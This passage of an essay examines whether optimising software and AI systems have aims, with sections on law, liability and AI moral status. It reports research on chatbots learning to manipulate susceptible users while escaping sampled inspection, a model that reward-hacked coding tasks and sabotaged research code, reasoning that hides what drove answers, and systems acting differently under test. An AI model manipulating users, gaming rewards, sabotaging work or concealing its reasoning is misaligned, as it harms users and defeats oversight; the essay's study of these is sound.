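| Bad advice for susceptible users only | 0.98 × 80 + 0.02 × 90 = 80.2% |

Training that rewards approval therefore favours the third pattern if something in the conversation distinguishes the two kinds of user. The gain is less than one percentage point, so a company that looked only at the average would hardly notice it. An inspector who tested the chatbot with 20 randomly chosen users would have about a two in three chance of including no susceptible ones.

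Targeting looks more purposeful than anything the delivery platform does. The model treats people differently according to whether manipulation will work on them, as a manipulator who wanted approval would. But training could also have reinforced different answers to different kinds of message without the model representing approval at all. One could test between these explanations by telling the trained model that a particular susceptible user will give a thumbs up whatever it answers. If it still gave that user bad advice, it was probably not doing so to get approval.

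The users in this experiment were simulated, and Williams and Carroll chose how the susceptible ones would respond. The result is therefore good evidence of what such training can produce, but little evidence of how many real people are susceptible. Filtering the training data with another language model or adding more safety training helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

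### Recommenders that change their audience

A recommendation program can learn to predict its users' clicks, and it can also make the users themselves more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by David Krueger and colleagues, calls this effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in the data a program receives that the program itself has caused. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the program doesn't act on it.

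In Krueger and colleagues' simplest test, a program repeatedly chooses between two options. The first gives a larger immediate reward but lowers the rewards available in the next round, while the second gives a smaller immediate reward but raises them. The researchers set the program to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should always take the first option. They then added an outer layer of training that ran several copies of the program side by side and periodically replaced the weaker copies with stronger ones. Some programs then learned to take the second option. Each copy still had the same objective, but copies that happened to take the second option scored better over many rounds, so the outer layer kept them. Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without the outer layer.

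The researchers also simulated an article recommendation service in which what users see affects their interests and their willingness to return. Strong versions of the outer layer improved the service's predictions by changing the audience. The remedy was to keep moving the copies between groups of users, so that a copy that had made one group more predictable would no longer be with that group to benefit.

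The delivery platform could develop the same problem. Its weekly comparison doesn't measure any effect that takes longer than a week to appear. But suppose the company used slightly different versions of the software in ten cities, and each January copied the version with the most deliveries to all of them. A version whose early bonuses happened to get riders into the habit of working late would have an advantage all year. After several Januaries, the surviving software might be very good at creating habits in riders, though each version still only compared two weekly totals. Moving the versions to new cities every week would remove most of this advantage.

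Selection over longer periods can favour effects that no copy of the software is trying to produce. This explanation is simpler than saying that the outer layer gives the software a longer-term aim, since it would be strange if swapping the cities, which changes neither the code nor its objective, were enough to prevent such an aim from forming. To predict whether a program will influence its users, one therefore has to know its objective, how the developers trained it and which versions they kept.

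### Tax planners with a written objective

Researchers who experiment with artificial tax planners write down the planner's objective, so they don't have to guess at it from the rates, as economists do with the actual tax system. The best-known early example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2020. Simulated workers with different skills gathered materials, traded and built houses, while a planner set their tax rates. Both the workers and the planner learned by reinforcement, so the planner had to deal with workers who adjusted to its rates. Some workers learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

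The planner's score was equality multiplied by productivity. If equality is 0.5 and output is 1,000, the score is 500. If raising equality to 0.6 reduces output to 900, the score rises to 540, so the planner should make that change. The researchers, not the planner, had decided how much output to give up for a gain in equality. They reported a score 16 per cent higher than a standard formula for optimal taxes achieved.

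More recent versions use language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), up to 100 simulated workers, described using American census data, decide how much to work. A planner proposes rates for the US tax brackets and sees how the workers respond. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner made incomes more equal without reducing productivity much. These are small simulations. The workers in *LLM Economist* have fixed skills and respond to a new tax at once, and a single fairly small language model plays all the roles.

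The planners are goal-directed in the sense that they change the rates when workers respond in new ways. This doesn't show that they want a fairer society. If the researchers replaced equality with the income of left-handed people, we would expect the learning planner to pursue that just as readily. *LLM Economist* warns that people could use the tool to design policies favouring selected groups. A planner that would pursue any score it was given has a goal only in the sense that the delivery platform has one.

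When the planner is a language model, its written objective may not be the only influence on what it proposes. Its training text contains many opinions about what taxes are fair, and *LLM Economist* acknowledges that the simulation inherits assumptions from the model. A planner might propose high rates on top incomes because those rates scored well or because its training text contained many arguments for them. Researchers could check by rewarding the opposite policy and seeing how quickly the rates change.

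### Training measures, aims and stated reasons

The pricing audit is evidence that a system trained to maximise profit need not want profit. The Q-learning programs were trained only on profit, yet they missed ways to earn more and couldn't keep prices high with new partners. They had learned habits that worked in the conditions they were trained in.

A trained system can also follow its measure of success too literally. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which a language model learned to score well on programming tasks by cheating instead of solving them. The model then behaved worse in unrelated tests, and tried to sabotage research code. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour elsewhere largely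 disappeared. The measure and the cheating were the same in both cases, so neither was enough to determine how the model would behave elsewhere.

Identifying a language model's aims is hard partly because we can't rely on the reasons it gives. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a shopkeeper into colluding with other sellers, it answered no. This was not necessarily a lie, since the pricing models never made an agreement with anyone, but a shopkeeper who relied on that answer might still charge nearly as much as a monopolist would.

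Reasoning that a model writes out before it answers seems more informative, but it can omit something that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. The researchers also trained models in several settings where hints pointed to wrong answers that earned the reward. The models learned to give those answers almost every time, but in most of these settings the hint appeared in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

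Fish and colleagues test a model's stated reasons by changing them and checking whether its prices change. Suppose the delivery company replaced its weekly comparison with a language model, which raised late pay and wrote that this would keep riders from working for a competitor. The company could replace that sentence with one about hot dinners and let the model choose again. If the model chose the same late pay, the sentence probably had little effect on the decision. If it chose a lower amount, the company would know that the sentence had influenced the model, but the model might have had other reasons that it never wrote down.

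## Responsibility and moral status if the system does or does not want

Suppose a rider who has worked until midnight for months rides through a red light, half asleep, and breaks her leg. She will want to know who is responsible, and it may seem to matter whether the software wanted her out so late. Whether the software wanted this may also seem to affect whether it has moral claims of its own, so that someone could wrong it by switching it off.

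Responsibility and moral claims don't always go together. A newborn has strong claims on other people but isn't responsible for anything. A company can owe the rider compensation, yet few people think closing it wrongs the company itself as well as its staff and owners. So a system might have the kind of want that matters for responsibility but lack the kind that matters for moral status, or the reverse.

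### How the law finds a company's intent

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. To apply them to companies, courts have to decide whose states of mind count as the company's.

The simplest way to attribute intent to a company is to count the intent of any employee who was doing the company's work. Managers of the New York Central railroad had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company, and in 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the railroad's conviction by treating their intent as the railroad's. English courts traditionally counted only the people at the top. When a Tesco supermarket charged a customer full price for washing powder advertised at a discount, the House of Lords held in 1971 that the shop's manager was too junior for his carelessness to count as the company's. In 2023 Parliament extended the English rule to senior managers for economic crimes. A third method adds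 up what different employees know. In 1987 an American appeal court accepted that a bank could know it had to report a customer's cash withdrawals because its employees knew enough between them, even if none of them knew everything.

These methods give different answers about the delivery platform. The engineer who wrote the comparison intended more deliveries, and the directors may never have thought about evenings. But one analyst has noticed that shifts are getting longer, and someone in rider support has read forty complaints about exhaustion. If we add up what they know, the company knows that its bonuses are tiring people out. This is closer to Bentham's oblique intention than to intent in the sense used here, because nobody chose the bonuses in order to tire anyone. For some purposes the law treats oblique intention as enough. A standard American summary of the law of civil wrongs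 says that someone who goes ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain is treated "as if he had in fact desired to produce the result".

American constitutional law is stricter about intent when it judges legislatures. Massachusetts once gave military veterans absolute preference for many state jobs, and over 98 per cent of its veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the law because the legislature had passed it at most "in spite of" its effect on women, not "because of" it. By the same reasoning, a tax schedule that leaves married women worse off would be unconstitutional discrimination only if the legislature had chosen it partly to have that effect. This test requires a court to find an aim in a body whose members may have voted for different reasons.

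All these methods rely on people to establish an organisation's state of mind. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have had human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. AI agents can now act on their own without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable person fills that role. The delivery platform is a less extreme case because it has managers, but they didn't make the decision that kept the rider out.

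### Rules that look to effects

Lawmakers can avoid much of this difficulty by writing rules about results. The European Union's AI Act partly does so in Article 5(1)(a), which bans some manipulative systems. The ban applies only if four conditions all hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
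3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

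The third condition doesn't require intent, because it includes the words "or the effect". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm this with the example of a wellbeing chatbot meant to help people live healthily. If the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, the ban can apply even though the provider never intended this. It matters whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions.

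The second condition mentions techniques that are *purposefully* manipulative, but the Commission says that no human needs to have that purpose. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rate its answers approve of them. Williams and Carroll trained chatbots that learned to manipulate the few users who rewarded manipulation. The Commission's reading would presumably cover such a chatbot if it seriously harmed real people. The Commission even accepts in its guidelines that the system itself may be pursuing the manipulative objective.

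But they also exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken precautions. To apply this exclusion, a regulator has to distinguish what a system is aiming at from its side effects, which is much the same problem as deciding whether the platform selects for deliveries or for hours. So the regulator may still need to ask what the system was selecting for, even though the rule makes it unnecessary to ask what the company wanted.

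It is hard to say how regulators will handle this. The guidelines are not binding. A year after the ban took effect in February 2025, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement.

The ban might not apply to the delivery platform, because a program that only compares two totals may be too simple to count as an AI system under the Act. Even if it does count, an openly advertised bonus is neither subliminal nor deceptive. Riders know what late work pays and can turn it down, so their ability to decide is intact, however tired they get.

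A small change could alter this. Suppose one scheme raises the number of orders needed for a bonus from 20 to 25, but because of a fault the app still shows riders their progress towards 20. Riders stay out for a bonus they have little chance of earning, deliveries go up, and the software keeps the scheme. The display misleads riders, although nobody intended it to. If accidents were likely as a result, all four conditions might hold.

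Another European law, the 2024 directive on platform work, fits the ordinary case better because it doesn't require proof of intent or deception. It forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on their workers or endanger their health. This protection covers only riders who legally count as employees. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 2026.

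### Risky agents without intentions

The legal scholars Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think the law should treat AI in general along these lines. They hold that present AI programs do not have intentions the way people do, so if liability depends on intention, companies might avoid it by using a program instead of a person.

They propose that courts, where necessary, ascribe intentions to a program by presuming that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They also propose that where a rule would require a human to have acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, courts ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. If the law already sets a higher standard, as it does for someone who manages another person's money, that standard should also apply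 when a program does the job.

One of Ayres and Balkin's examples is a chatbot that invents a list of crimes when someone asks what crimes a certain man has committed. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask this about a chatbot. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product, and would ask whether its makers chose the training material carefully, tested the chatbot and filtered its output. A warning to users would not excuse a careless design. A person who publishes the list does have intentions. If she wrote her prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, whether or not it was true, they think the law should treat that as malice.

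Their main argument starts from why the law ever requires intent. They think the best reasons concern human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the sender had some awareness of how threatening the messages were, partly because people might otherwise censor themselves. A program has no liberty to protect and can't censor itself out of fear.

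However, the threat of lawsuits can deter the people who make the program. A company that risks a lawsuit over every careless sentence may stop its chatbot from discussing politicians at all, and readers will lose true information along with the false. Ayres and Balkin consider readers' interests, but reply that these don't normally give speech more protection than the speaker's own rights do. A better reply may be that "reasonable care" can take account of the harm done by excessive caution.

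If we presume that programs intend whatever is foreseeable, we also lose the distinction between means and side effects. The platform's software would count as intending the riders' tiredness as well as their late hours. This is harmless when deciding who should pay for a broken leg, but it would be a mistake to cite the ruling later as evidence that the software wanted the riders to be tired.

A court that followed Ayres and Balkin would ask whether a reasonable company running the delivery platform would have noticed the longer evenings and limited them. After three years of complaints, the answer is clearly yes. For the first few months, the company might say that nobody could have predicted that comparing delivery counts would lengthen shifts. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that developers shouldn't escape responsibility because the exact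 way an AI system caused harm was new or obscure. The company may not have foreseen how the schemes would evolve, but it could have foreseen that paying people for deliveries might lead them to work too long.

### Measuring functional intentionality

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) worry more that nobody will be responsible. As systems plan further ahead and act more on their own, developers may lack the state of mind that the law requires, and users may be too far from the decision. The system itself can't bear legal duties. Ayres and Balkin would answer that the law should require something other than a state of mind. Chiappetta and Mahari want to measure how much a system behaves like an intentional agent, so that people can supervise it more closely before it does harm.

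They call this functional intentionality and say that it doesn't imply consciousness or legal personhood. Their test scores a system from 0 to 4 on five dimensions and averages the scores. An average below 1 puts the system at level 0, from 1 to just under 2 at level 1, from 2 to just under 3 at level 2, from 3 to just under 3.6 at level 3, and 3.6 or higher at level 4. In their example, an imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. They therefore suggest that the lawyer should approve its key clauses and restrict the changes it can make alone.

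The table shows how two people might score the delivery platform's weekly comparison. The scores are invented.

| Dimension | What it covers | Strict scorer | Generous scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Behaviour organised around a stable objective | 2 | 4 |
| Foresight | Anticipating later consequences | 0 | 0 |
| Volition | Starting things without a prompt | 0 | 2 |
| Temporal commitment | Keeping to a goal over time and through disruption | 1 | 4 |
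| Coherence | Steps that fit together as means to an end | 1 | 3 |
| Average | | 0.8 (level 0) | 2.6 (level 2) |

The strict scorer thinks the software starts a trial every Monday only because it is programmed to. The generous scorer points out that nobody has to prompt it, and that it kept favouring deliveries through a year of strikes and holidays. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that human scorers would agree, or validated the test in practice. They also warn that a system might behave differently when someone is testing it.

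A larger difficulty is that a low score doesn't mean a system is safe. The comparison scores 0 for foresight because it can't anticipate that tired riders will have accidents, which is part of what makes it dangerous. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest reducing a system's foresight by limiting how far it can plan. This could stop a clever system from scheming, but also from anticipating harm. They say the thresholds should vary with the setting and its risks, but a regulator who adjusts for risk may find that the risk decides most cases and the score adds little.

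The test is more helpful if the company considers replacing the comparison with a language model that plans bonuses a month ahead. The score would rise, and Chiappetta and Mahari would recommend safeguards such as detailed logs and a manager's approval for important changes. That seems right, because such a planner might keep riders out late in a way no engineer had thought of, such as by offering loans they could repay only by working nights. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, uses the test in its account of goal-directed behaviour.

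The score does not settle who should compensate the injured rider, though *The Functional Intentionality Test (FIT)*, a Stanford description of the project, says that enough functional intentionality could trigger liability as well as closer scrutiny. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) comes closer to an answer. It separates whether an AI system is a legal person from whether its conduct counts as intentional, and lists factors a court could use to decide the second question for a particular legal purpose. The same software might then count as intending long hours under a working-time law, but not as acting intentionally under a criminal assault law.

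### Penalties and blame

So far the law has dealt with people and companies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that it will also have to penalise AI agents directly, because owners often won't know what their agents are doing. The paper proposes a new kind of company, the A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. If the A-corp broke the law, it would lose money and computing power that its AI managers needed for their goals, so the managers would have a reason to obey. The paper calls this logic "purely pragmatic", meaning that it doesn't require the AI managers to be conscious.

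A penalty can deter a system only if the system responds to it. Fining the delivery platform's software would do nothing, because its weekly comparison ignores money. But if an engineer subtracted 500 deliveries from a scheme's total for every accident, the software would begin to drop dangerous schemes. We can predict this without settling whether the software wants anything. The fixed strategy can't respond to any penalty, although the player who chose it could.

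Blame seems to need more than this. When we blame someone, we usually suppose she could understand why her action was wrong and could have acted differently for that reason. The comparison can't do either, so resenting it would be as pointless as resenting a thermostat. A legislature is a better candidate. List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* that an organised group can be fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A legislature that debates a tax on poor families, hears evidence about its likely effects and passes it anyway arguably meets all three conditions. By this standard, a system must be able to respond to moral reasons but may not need to feel anything.

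### From wants to moral claims

If a system's wants give it moral claims, people might have duties to the system and not only to those it affects. The argument runs as follows:

1. If something wants an outcome, it is better off when it gets that outcome.
2. If something can be better or worse off, it has interests.
3. If something has interests, they count morally for its own sake.
4. So anything that wants something has moral claims.

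The first premise comes from a popular theory of wellbeing, which holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The third premise explains why it is wrong to kick a dog even if no person objects. Each premise seems reasonable when applied to people and animals.

If Schroeder's theory of desire is correct and the delivery platform's software therefore wants deliveries, a restaurant strike would harm the software as well as riders and customers. The experiments described earlier suggest that the software's goal is actually the recorded total, so an engineer could benefit it greatly by feeding it enormous invented numbers. A charity could then do a vast amount of good by running a million copies of the program and feeding them all invented totals. Almost everyone will think there is a mistake somewhere in this reasoning.

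If a legislature has aims of its own, as List and Pettit think some groups do, then defeating its budget would harm the legislature as well as the people who wanted that budget. If every group organised well enough to have aims also had moral claims, ten people could greatly increase the weight of their interests by forming many committees. Three people can form four groups of two or more members, and ten can form 1,013.

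One could reject the first premise by denying that the software wants anything. This is plausible for the weekly comparison, but it does not address the legislature, and more elaborate software may come close to wanting on several theories. Most philosophers who accept that such systems might have wants look for a further condition the systems must meet before those wants count morally.

### Requiring consciousness

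The most common proposal is that only conscious beings have moral claims, because nothing can matter *to* something that has no experiences. A stricter version requires sentience, the capacity for pleasure or suffering. Strawson's Weather Watchers, who long for sunshine but can't act to get it, would have claims under either version, since they enjoy the weather. David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", conscious beings who have goals but never feel pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be seriously wrong to kill them for our convenience, which suggests that sentience is too strict a requirement.

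If moral claims require consciousness, the delivery platform's software almost certainly has none. Whether the legislature has any depends on which theory of consciousness is right. In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), List argues tentatively that groups are not conscious. He relies on integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on how much more information a system's parts hold jointly than separately. Under this theory, when one system contains another, only the more integrated one can be conscious. The cells in a legislator's brain exchange far more information than legislators do through speeches and votes, so the theory implies that the legislators are conscious and the legislature isn't. List concludes that groups shouldn't have the moral status that people have, though they can still be responsible for what they do.

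More than a hundred researchers signed a public letter in 2023 calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. Eric Schwitzgebel's conclusion about groups is nearly the opposite of the theory's. In a 2015 paper, he claims that if consciousness is a product of physical organisation, as most scientists assume, then the United States is probably conscious, because it processes information, monitors itself and responds to its surroundings in very complicated ways. He recognises that this is hard to believe. But the usual reasons for dismissing it, such as that a country's parts are spread out in space, don't seem to have much to do with consciousness.

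In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini question whether a system must be conscious to have wellbeing. They consider language agents, programs that store beliefs, plans and memories as text and use a language model to act on them. They argue that such programs already have beliefs and desires according to several leading theories of mind. Combined with a leading theory of wellbeing, this implies that some of these programs can be better or worse off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved this, but they think there is a significant chance that it is true of present systems or soon will be.

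Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a system could have wellbeing without being conscious. One reason to take this seriously is that many people think a person's life can go badly in ways that person never experiences. A man whose wife and friends secretly despise him seems worse off than he believes, although he feels happy. If something he doesn't experience can harm him, it is less obvious why harm should require experience. But it doesn't immediately follow that a system could be harmed without being conscious, because being conscious might be what gives a person a stake in how his life goes, even if he is never aware of some things that affect it.

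James Fanciullo replied in *Are Current AI Systems Capable of Well-Being?* (2025) that the best versions of the theories of wellbeing don't support the conclusion that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw from them. Chris Heathwood's distinction between two senses of wanting helps show how this could be true for desires. A rider who hates working late but does it to pay off a debt wants to work late in the sense that she is disposed to do it, but not in the sense that she finds it attractive. It is hard to see how the late work in itself benefits her. If only the second kind of want matters for wellbeing, a program's reliable pursuit of a plan doesn't show that it is better off when the plan succeeds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument would then need evidence that something attracts the program, and if attraction is a feeling, whether the program is conscious matters again.

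Anil Seth, a neuroscientist, argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that ordinary computers are therefore unlikely to be conscious however intelligent their programs become. If he is right and moral status requires consciousness, the platform's code could not give it moral status.

### Requiring a richer kind of agency

The other main proposal is that wants matter morally when they belong to a sufficiently sophisticated agent. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, distinguishes three levels of agency. An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also consider its own attitudes and endorse or reject them. A rational agent can assess whether it has good reasons for those attitudes and adopt principles to live by. The paper uses "robust agency" for the kinds of agency that might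 be enough for moral status even without consciousness.

The delivery platform does not reach the first level if, as argued earlier, comparing two totals involves no beliefs or plans. A language model that set bonuses and wrote down its reasons could also write a paragraph rejecting its own earlier plan, which might make it appear to reach the second level. That paragraph would be weak evidence that the model has attitudes to reject, because language models learn from text in which people reject their own plans.

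*Representation and Agency* (Shea, 2026) adds a condition that most accounts of AI agency have overlooked. Shea thinks a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and directing its behaviour at a single purpose. DoorDash's two poorly coordinated systems would do badly by this standard. The invented platform never contradicts itself, but only because it has a single rule.

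Shea's subject is what makes something an agent, not whether agents have moral claims. But if unity of purpose contributed to moral status, a well-run legislature would have a stronger claim to it than any of this software. A legislature debates its own aims, drops those that conflict with the budget, and can adopt a constitution that limits its future aims. Requiring a richer kind of agency therefore answers the objection about invented totals, but it doesn't obviously answer the one about committees.

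Reflecting on one's desires can't be a requirement for every being with moral status, because newborn babies and rats don't do it, and most people think it is wrong to hurt them. Long, Sebo and colleagues avoid this problem by treating consciousness and robust agency as two separate routes to moral status, so that a being needs only one of them. On that view, a rat has moral status because it can suffer, and an unfeeling machine that reflected deeply on its goals might have it too. Someone who thinks that only experience matters will say that such a machine has nothing to lose. But it is harder to explain why the machine doesn't deserve respect if people deserve it because they can choose their own aims.

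Long, Sebo and colleagues leave this question open, but argue that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic, and that companies should acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies for treating them appropriately. "Realistic" has to exclude very small chances, or even the weekly comparison will get some consideration. In an earlier paper, Sebo and Long suggested giving moral consideration to any being with at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious. The comparison surely falls below that threshold, but anyone who gives Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States even a 1 per cent chance of being right would have to give the country moral consideration too.
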